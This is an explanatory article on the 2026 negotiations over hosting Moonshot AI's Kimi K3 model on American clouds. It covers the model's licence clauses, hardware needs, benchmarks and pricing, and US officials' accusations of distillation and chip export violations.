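# The 2026 talks on hosting Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds

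## Background: Moonshot AI and Chinese models on American clouds before July 2026

In August 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of AI models, was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over its newest model, Kimi K3. The three would offer K3 on their cloud platforms and give Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). In September Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models, and 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a short item for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that revenue sharing had begun.

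Moonshot's bargaining position was odd because it had already published K3 for anyone to download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that by the end of July customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud could use the model through Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for others. Google Cloud had also described several ways of running K3 on its machines by then. Cloud companies had reason to discuss paying for K3 because of its licence, whereas the licence of the earlier Kimi K2 did not require any of them to pay.

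### Open weights, tokens and who runs the model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets through training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish their weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under the terms of its licence.

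Customers pay for a model's work by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Input tokens (what the customer sends) usually cost less than output tokens (what the model writes). In December 2025, Microsoft began selling an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, through Foundry, the part of Azure where it sells AI models. It charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens (Savage, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking Now in Microsoft Foundry*).

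A company can use an open-weight model on a cloud in two main ways. With managed hosting, the cloud company runs the model and sells access per token. With self-deployment, the customer rents machines from the cloud company, downloads the weights and runs the model itself.

Suppose an insurer wants summaries of 10,000 claim letters a day. Each letter is 2,000 tokens long, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply, including its intermediate reasoning. With managed hosting, the insurer's software sends the letters to Azure and gets the summaries back. At Microsoft's December prices, this costs $37 a day, $12 for input and $25 for output, and the insurer pays nothing on days without letters. With self-deployment, the insurer has to rent a group of AI chips by the hour and find engineers to keep the model running, because Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and takes up roughly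 half a terabyte even in compressed form. The chips cost the same whether or not there are letters to process. At this volume the insurer would almost certainly choose managed hosting, but it might choose self-deployment if it had a thousand times as many letters or wanted to use a version of the model that its own staff had modified.

According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026), companies that deploy open models often need more technical expertise and chips rented from a cloud provider. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters made deployment harder still, and analysts cited by Reuters expected few customers to run it on their own infrastructure.

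Managed services offer security as well as cost advantages. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering the arrival of two Chinese model families on Bedrock, explained that the models were available free, but customers who used them through Amazon's service also got its encryption and access controls. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division) also promises that customers' data stays within their region and does not go to the model's developer. That promise matters more with a Chinese model, since an American insurer's letters, for example, would stay on Amazon's machines and never reach Beijing. If the insurer instead bought tokens directly from Moonshot through its API (the connection by which one program sends requests to another), Moonshot would handle the letters.

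The two cloud routes also differ in billing. Under managed hosting, the cloud company counts tokens and bills for the model itself, so a percentage of that bill is easy to define. Under self-deployment, it bills for machines, and the bill does not have to identify which model ran on them.

### Moonshot AI to mid-2026

Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who trained at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Moonshot in 2023. Its backers include the Chinese internet groups Alibaba and Tencent and the investment firm 5Y Capital, according to China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026).

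Most press reports of Moonshot's valuation rely on unnamed people describing talks, and they are only roughly consistent. TMTPost's *China's Moonshot AI in Talks for New Funding Round* reported that in late 2025 the company was discussing a round that might value it at about $4 billion. By 26 March 2026, according to China Daily, it had secured more than $700 million earlier in the year and was discussing up to $1 billion more at a valuation of about $18 billion. Reuters later reported that Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May. But on 8 June, Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported that the company was still "on the verge of closing" a round led by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, at a valuation of $20 billion including the new money. Reuters and Bloomberg may be describing the same round but dating it differently. Bloomberg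 also reported that Moonshot had begun early talks on another round, its third in six months, for as much as $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion.

The asking price rose from $4 billion to $30 billion in well under a year, but both figures were under negotiation. The $20 billion figure from the Meituan round is firmer.

Moonshot's plans for a stock market listing also shifted toward Hong Kong. Late in 2025 the company denied having fixed plans to list the following year, while people close to it told TMTPost that management was talking to banks and considering a dual listing in New York and Hong Kong. By March 2026 Moonshot had discussed a Hong Kong listing with China International Capital Corp and Goldman Sachs, China Daily reported, but the plans were at an early stage and might not go ahead. The company had an obvious motive, since two rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, which develops the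 GLM models, had listed in Hong Kong in January and by late March were each valued at roughly $40 billion. In August Reuters still described Moonshot as preparing for a potential Hong Kong listing.

A growing share of Moonshot's revenue came from abroad. The company began charging for Kimi K2 in October 2025. After releasing the next version, K2.5, in January 2026, it told investors that overseas revenue had passed domestic revenue and that its paying users worldwide had grown fourfold, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. In early March, its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its regular income at the current rate, passed $100 million, which is small relative to a $20 billion valuation. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) attributes the revenue figure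 to the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

Limited computing capacity was holding back Moonshot's sales. CnTechPost reported that demand for K2.5 quickly used up the capacity Moonshot could offer through its API, and that some business customers offered spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars to get priority. American export controls kept the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that year, according to Fortune. Zhang was explaining why the company had concentrated on research and efficiency, but the shortage also affects sales, because Moonshot needs chips to run its models for customers as well as to train them. When an American cloud company hosts Kimi, it supplies the chips to run it.

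### Chinese models on the three clouds

Well before K3, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all selling Chinese models that they managed themselves. Amazon started in March 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS says it was the first cloud provider to offer R1 without making customers rent a machine for it. AWS announced DeepSeek-V3.1 on its Bedrock service on 18 September 2025, in *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available fully managed in Amazon Bedrock*, and added Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the same time. Microsoft also sold DeepSeek models, including two versions of V3.2 priced per token, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Azure Adds DeepSeek-V3.2 Models Focused on Enterprise AI Reasoning*.

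Google, Amazon and Microsoft all added Kimi to their clouds within 25 days in late 2025. Google released Kimi K2 Thinking as a managed model on 13 November, according to Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. The same page tells customers how to deploy the model themselves from Model Garden, Google's model catalogue. On 2 December Amazon added K2 Thinking to Bedrock in a batch of 18 models, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) described as its largest expansion to date. The batch also included models from Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Microsoft followed on 8 December.

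The next batch on Bedrock, unlike the previous one, came entirely from Chinese developers. On 10 February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced Kimi K2.5 and five models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba. AWS called the six "the most capable open weights models available today". On 18 March, AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two more, GLM 5 and MiniMax M2.5.

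Of the three, Microsoft kept closest to Moonshot's newest releases. Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* shows that it offered the January model. Two successors followed, with versions dated 20 April in Microsoft's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) and 15 June in Microsoft's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026). Microsoft sold all three as "Direct from Azure" models, meaning that it secures and manages them and customers deal with no third party. It added the June model even though a congressional investigation concerning Chinese AI had opened in April 2026. Amazon was slower to add new Kimi models. On 12 August 2026, the *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), a technical guide to which open models run on which AWS services, still listed K2.5 as the Kimi model in Bedrock's managed catalogue.

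Google Cloud, by contrast, gave notice on 21 July 2026 that it would retire its managed version of Kimi K2 Thinking on 21 October, and it pointed customers to self-deployment. The notice covered 16 managed models, 12 of them Chinese. The others included Meta's Llama 3.3 and one of OpenAI's open models, so the notice is weak evidence of any decision specifically about China.

With Amazon, Moonshot had a relationship that went beyond a place in the catalogue. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), an article of 10 July in a Chinese technology outlet that reads much like a company announcement, set out its parts:

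- Moonshot used AWS data centres and networks in several regions to serve its own customers worldwide.
- Developers could train and run the open Kimi models on SageMaker, Amazon's service for machine-learning work, or call K2.5 on Bedrock, where more of the newest Kimi models were to follow.
- Kimi was on sale in AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, with payment by use, and Moonshot could find business customers through Amazon's network of partner firms.
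- The two companies planned joint products for finance, healthcare and manufacturing.

Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, said the company focuses on its models and leaves partners such as AWS to adapt them to each industry.

*AWS在中国押注Agentic AI拐点* (2026), an analysis published on 28 June by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, examines why Amazon wanted to work with Moonshot. Amazon's capital spending for 2026 had climbed to $200 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure, and AWS needed customers who would use computing power in bulk, such as Chinese AI companies expanding abroad. Moonshot also gave AWS a well-known name to show other Chinese companies, much as Microsoft had OpenAI to advertise its cloud. Moonshot got access to data centres around the world, an introduction to corporate buyers and the reassurance of Amazon's compliance standards. Huxiu compared this to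 the way AWS had already helped Chinese games companies and online retailers sell overseas.

In that arrangement Moonshot is largely Amazon's customer and pays it for data centres. Moonshot would presumably also earn some income from selling its own service on the marketplace. Neither article mentions Amazon paying Moonshot any of what it earned from Kimi on Bedrock.

### What the earlier licence asked of large companies

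Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, did not require Amazon or any other company to pay a fee or ask permission to use the model. It is based on the MIT licence, a short, standard open-source licence that lets people do nearly anything with the code, including sell it, provided that they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's version grants the same rights "free of charge" and adds one condition. A company that uses the model, or anything derived from it, in a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on the user interface.

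A cloud catalogue meets that condition almost automatically, since customers have to see a model's name to choose it. The clause mattered more for companies that build on Kimi and sell the result under another name. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, had used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, according to Fortune. Even for a company in Cursor's position, the licence could require at most an on-screen credit.

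In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the K2 licence with the K3 licence of July 2026, which required large companies selling access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The K2 licence did not let Moonshot withhold the model from a cloud company that declined to pay.

There is no public record of Microsoft, Amazon or Google paying Moonshot for the right to host any Kimi model before K3. Their launch announcements do not mention payment, though a private contract could exist, perhaps for early access or engineering help, and cloud companies seldom publish such terms. But Reuters wrote that the deal proposed in August could be the first big revenue-sharing pact between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud company. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, which relied on Reuters,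 also called it a first. In September, *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, from the Chinese outlet TMTPost, made the same claim. Until then, the licence let Microsoft keep all of the $2.50 that Azure customers paid per million output tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking.

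## July 2026: Kimi K3 and the licence that required a separate agreement

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling access the same day through its own apps and API. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) dates the launch to 17 July, most likely because of the time difference between China and the United States. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. According to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), it had scheduled the release for midnight Universal Time, which was still the evening of 26 July in the United States. For the eleven days before the weights were published, K3 was available only through Moonshot. The licence released with the weights changed the terms for cloud companies.

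### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of them belong to small subnetworks called experts, in a design known as a mixture of experts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that the model has 93 layers, all but one of which contain 896 experts. When a token reaches one of these layers, a component called the router picks 16 of those experts to process it. Two more experts process every token. In total, about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the model, are used for any one token.

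This design saves computation but not memory. The router chooses experts for each token at every layer, so one word in an insurance claim letter may need 16 experts and the next word a largely different 16. The host cannot predict which ones. When hundreds of customers send requests at once, nearly all the experts will be in use within moments, and fetching them from disk each time would take far longer than the calculation itself. All the weights therefore have to stay in the AI chips' memory.

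How much memory that takes depends on how precisely the host stores each parameter. K3's model card specifies a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Willison noted on the day of the release that the files total 1.56 terabytes. They are larger than the simple sum because the format adds a scaling factor for every group of 32 weights and Moonshot kept some parts of the model, including the attention layers, at higher precision.

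Data centres commonly install AI chips (GPUs) in servers of eight. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.13 terabytes. Kimi K2 Thinking fits on such a server with memory left over, but K3 does not fit. Eight of the newer B300 chips, with up to 288 gigabytes each, hold about 2.3 terabytes. That is enough for K3 and leaves around 0.7 terabytes for the model's running records of conversations.

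Fitting the model into memory is only the minimum. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, recommends at least 64 chips, or eight servers, joined by fast connections. A host spreads the model's experts over many chips, and each token's data has to travel between them, so slow connections would slow the whole system. A cluster of that size costs nearly as much idle as busy, so it best suits a company that can share it among many customers. The three clouds have more customers than almost anyone.

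### Performance and price at release

In its launch post, Moonshot placed K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" with both. Fortune reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the post those words describe a single test, in which the models rewrote low-level code to run faster on AI chips.

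Independent testing broadly matched Moonshot's own ranking. K3 scored 57 at release on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, reports that this score placed K3 third, about level with Claude Opus 4.8.

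The individual results vary more. In *Kimi K3*, a user called DD54 reposted Moonshot's model card with its full table of scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can do engineering work from a command line, K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of one another. K3 beat Fable 5 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, but Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of those tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

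Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* doubted that K3 would come so close to Fable 5 in real work, arguing that developers of open-weight models often tune them to do well on benchmarks. It offered no test of K3 to support this. Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA v2 partly addresses the doubt by rating models on the quality of their work on tasks from real occupations. K3 was 61 points behind Fable 5. On the usual reading of such ratings, a judge comparing the two models' work would prefer K3's about 41% of the time.

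The table compares K3 with three American models and GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model. The prices, speeds and costs come from Taboga, and the GDPval-AA ratings come from the model card.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of running the Intelligence Index | GDPval-AA v2 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 | 1686 |
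| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 | 1747 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 | 1736 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 | 1593 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 | 1510 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 uses more of them, so the saving on a finished task is smaller. It produced about 130 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with 63 million for the median model. Running the index on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison. Taboga concluded it was a near-frontier model "priced like one". Moonshot charged a lower price of $0.30 per million tokens for input its system had recently processed and stored, which is common in programming work.

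The comparison with earlier Kimi models matters as much to a cloud company. The insurer with 10,000 letters a day would have paid Microsoft $37 a day for Kimi K2 Thinking. The same number of tokens costs $210 at K3's list price and $700 at Fable 5's. K3's output price is six times what Microsoft charged for K2 Thinking, so a percentage of the bill is also worth far more to Moonshot.

These scores are from July. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models than those in the table, and K3 was no longer the leading open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka ranked Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and put it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

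### The shortage of computing power

Moonshot ran short of chips within three days of the launch. On Sunday 19 July it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and brought its computing cluster close to its limit, TechNode (2026) reported. Moonshot acknowledged the strain on its GPUs in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. It reserved all its available computing power for existing subscribers. It planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

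Moonshot had also run out of capacity after K2.5 in January, but this time it was turning away consumers who wanted to pay. Other companies had the chips it lacked. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot could still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

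Moonshot had promised at the launch to publish the weights, before the rush of users, so the shortage cannot explain that decision. It does show what Moonshot stood to gain from outside hosts and lose under its old licence. With K2, any customer Moonshot could not serve might have gone to a host that owed it nothing. Alibaba had tried a different approach, offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, as the blog Interconnected pointed out. Moonshot had no comparable cloud business.

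### The licence, clause by clause

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, is about a page long. It opens with much the same free grant of rights as the K2 licence, covering the weights as well as the code. Five numbered clauses follow.

**Clause 1** requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

**Clause 2** is the new one. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a language model, either to run it or to train it further, in a way that leaves the third party with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Selling K3 by the token through an API is the plainest case. The definition leaves out two kinds of business:

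- Products for end users in which the model works only inside particular features. A coding assistant built on K3 would normally fall here.
- Services that merely pass requests on to a model that someone else hosts.

The clause applies to a company if it or an affiliate operates a Model as a Service business, and if the company and its affiliates together have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose". The requirement also covers modified versions, so a host cannot avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

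**Clause 3** keeps K2's branding rule and thresholds, but the name to display is now Kimi K3. Its $20 million figure refers to a single product's monthly revenue, whereas clause 2 uses a whole group's annual revenue.

**Clause 4** exempts internal use from clauses 2 and 3, provided outsiders get no access to the model, its capabilities or its outputs. It also exempts use through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners", which are hosts that Moonshot has approved. An insurer that buys K3 from an approved host therefore needs no agreement of its own, however large it is.

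**Clause 5** disclaims all warranties, including any warranty that K3 does not infringe others' rights. This leaves a host with some risk, given the American accusations about how Moonshot made the model.

The licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot first, but it sets no price and does not mention a revenue share. It does not commit Moonshot to offering everyone the same terms, or to signing an agreement at all. The demand for up to 30% of revenue came later, in the talks.

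### Which hosts need an agreement

A start-up with $3 million in annual revenue could sell K3 by the token to local businesses without asking Moonshot or paying it anything. It would be operating a Model as a Service, but its revenue would be below the threshold. There may not be many hosts like this. In the discussion forum on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user guessed that the hardware would cost around $1 million and argued that no company below the threshold could run the model, but a host can rent its chips. Still, as another user pointed out, the licence counts revenue, not profit, and hosts have high revenue along with high costs. At K3's list price, a host with no other income would exceed the threshold with about 260 customers the size of the insurer.

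A mid-sized host has no such leeway. For example, a company that earns $60 million a year, nearly all of it from hosting websites, and expects to make $200,000 from K3 would need an agreement before selling any tokens. This is because clause 2 counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, whether or not it comes from K3. A tiny AI host owned by a large telephone company would need an agreement for the same reason.

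Microsoft had revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, or $20 million roughly every 40 minutes, and it sells access to models through Foundry, so it meets both conditions. It would therefore need an agreement to use K3 for "any commercial purpose". That includes building K3 into a feature of Word and running the model itself, even though the feature would not be a Model as a Service. A software company of the same size that sold no access to models could build the same feature without an agreement. Amazon and Google are in the same position as Microsoft.

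The licence is less clear about self-deployment. When a customer rents machines from Azure and installs K3, the customer is the user, and whether clause 2 applies depends on the customer's business. But if a cloud company offers K3 as a ready-made installation that starts with one click, the licence does not specify whether the cloud company is itself using K3 commercially.

Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and thought it would apply to almost every cloud platform that resells models, from AWS to small companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The blog thought Moonshot would probably get a share of revenue from these agreements.

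Early prices fit that expectation but do not prove it. On 27 July seven hosts were selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to different hosts, and Willison found that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did. When DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence in 2025, any company could rent chips and undercut DeepSeek, so the cost of the chips limited the price. A host that has to pay Moonshot has less room to undercut Moonshot. But the hosts may instead have copied the list price on the first day, when demand was high and few others had the model running.

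On the day Moonshot released the weights, Interconnected noted that asking the three clouds for an agreement also made Moonshot's American income easier for the US government to cut off. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who served in the Biden administration, had argued that American courts might not let the government forbid companies to use weights they had simply downloaded, since a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A signed contract with Moonshot is much easier to treat as a business transaction, which the government has established powers to block.

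### Open source or open weight

Many sources called K3 open source, including the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and Caixin. Moonshot's own usage varied. Willison gave the company credit for consistently writing "open weight", and the model card uses that term. But the press release that Fortune quoted in July called K3 Moonshot's "most powerful open-source coding model to date".

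In software, "open source" has a fairly strict meaning, which the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, has maintained for more than two decades. Anyone must be free to use, study, change and share the software for any purpose, and the licence may not discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. Clause 2 of the K3 licence sets special terms for large companies in one line of business, so it is hard to see how the licence could qualify. Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat, writing on the Initiative's mailing list, thought that even the milder K2 licence probably did not conform. Fontana (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, found the branding clause badly worded and was unsure whether a licence could single out big companies in this way, though he noted that some differences in treatment are plainly acceptable.

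Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, raised a further objection, arguing that an AI model is open source only if its developer also publishes the training code and training data under licences that allow unrestricted use. When Jasser asked the Kimi app about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, it refused to answer, and outsiders could not tell from the published weights alone whether Moonshot had removed the subject from the training data or suppressed it afterwards. Jasser was writing two days before the weights came out and expected another modified MIT licence, but the actual licence was stricter.

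People on the other side mostly defend the restriction and say little about the definition. One user on Moonshot AI's forum called it "completely natural" for a company that had spent so much on a model to protect it from giant firms that could profit from hosting it, and pointed out that K3 remained free for personal use. The term itself is also partly open to argument because, as Scientific American noted, standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. That disagreement could justify the missing data, but not clause 2. Anyone can download the weights, and a company can run K3 without asking Moonshot if it uses the model only for its own internal work, though another forum user said that K3 was "not even open weights" because most companies able to host it would need permission.

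## July 2026: Washington accuses Moonshot and threatens a blacklist

American officials began talking about punishing Moonshot before the company had published K3's weights. On Monday 20 July 2026, four days after K3's launch, the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Tuesday. On Wednesday Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model and of obtaining Nvidia chips that American rules keep from Chinese companies.

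An American company thinking of hosting K3 had to consider whether the accusations were true and, more practically, what the government could do to a deal with Moonshot.

### The accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

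In a post on X, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, identified the model as Claude Fable 5. According to Stan (2026), in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, the post described a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and claimed that Moonshot switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. Kratsios accepted that some distillation is legitimate but objected to covert theft. Stan noted that he published no evidence.

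In February 2026, five months before K3, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which leaves roughly 3 million for Moonshot and DeepSeek combined. Anthropic traced Moonshot's campaign partly through data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

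In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) further alleged that Moonshot had served users Claude in place of Kimi and collected the exchanges for training. It also alleged that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies, and that some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If these allegations are true, the privacy risk comes from using Moonshot's own service, not from running K3 on a cloud company's machines.

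Anthropic can see who sends requests to Claude, so it is well placed to detect distillation. But it competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Its accounts make it fairly likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's outputs, but they provide weaker support for Kratsios's claim about Fable. Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had attributed to particular Chinese labs since February targeted its Opus-class models. Only one distillation case in the September report involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the report's introduction does not name the lab.

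The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and 37 days later Moonshot launched K3. Developers usually spend months on the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, so Moonshot could hardly have relied on Fable for that stage. It could have used Fable's answers in the later stages, when developers train a model on worked examples of programming and other tasks.

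### Replies to the distillation accusation

Moonshot's best-known denial came on the morning of 21 July, a day before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, was responding to a rumour that K3 was a "distilled small model". Huang told reporters that Moonshot had not made K3 by distilling an existing model and that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture, according to National Business Daily's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026). Huang cited a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and said it got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of text as Moonshot would otherwise get from 40 trillion. Huang also cited changes in how K3 handles long documents and passes information between its layers. Moonshot puts K3's overall efficiency gain over K2 at about 2.5 times.

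Even if all these claims are true, Moonshot could have designed K3's architecture from scratch and still trained the model partly on Claude's answers. Distillation concerns the material a model learns from, whereas architecture determines how it processes text. Publishing the weights and a technical report does not clear the company either, since neither gives a full record of the training data.

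*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, relied heavily on the same argument about architecture. It said distillation is like copying homework, which does not produce top marks, and quoted two Americans in support. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that people who think Chinese labs build good models only by stealing should wake up. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, called K3 an original design built from scratch. Neither had access to Moonshot's training data, but Lambert had met members of the Kimi team in China and was not surprised by the quality of their work.

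Dean Ball of OpenAI conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance, National Business Daily reported. His statement is stronger evidence because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and he was attacking K3 at the time. Anthropic, however, found in its own research that distillation could produce large improvements in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. Both could be right if Moonshot's researchers built a strong model and then used Claude's answers to improve it in particular areas.

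### The accusation about Nvidia chips

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand". The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips that the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms. A government memo had reaffirmed the ban in May, Stan reported, and officials had been looking into whether companies used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

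Kratsios alleged a breach of the export rules but did not say who owned the servers in Thailand, which could affect whether the rules applied. They apply most clearly when someone ships chips to a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary. The case would be less clear if a Thai data centre owned the chips and Moonshot rented time on them over the internet, because the Commerce Department has generally treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export.

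Kratsios was also less certain about K3 than some of the coverage was. The post said that Moonshot had used the chips "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews reposted Stan's article under the headline *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which drops "likely" and names a specific model.

There is very little independent evidence about the chips. Moonshot has not disclosed which ones it used for training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Feng reported that Alibaba's own chips and a system using Huawei's Ascend 910C could run K3, but a model can run on chips that were not used to train it. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered Stan's requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the administration's critics of Chinese AI and argued against a ban on Chinese models. Some summaries presented this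 as a reply to Kratsios, but Stan does not report Huang disputing that Moonshot had the chips.

### Bessent's threat

On 21 July, Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen from American ones. If they had, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day, hours after Kratsios's post, he also raised the Entity List, writing on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

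Both statements were conditional, and they covered two lists run by different departments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the sanctions list. The Commerce Department publishes the Entity List, and a committee that also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments votes on additions to it. Bessent could therefore act more directly on sanctions than on the Entity List.

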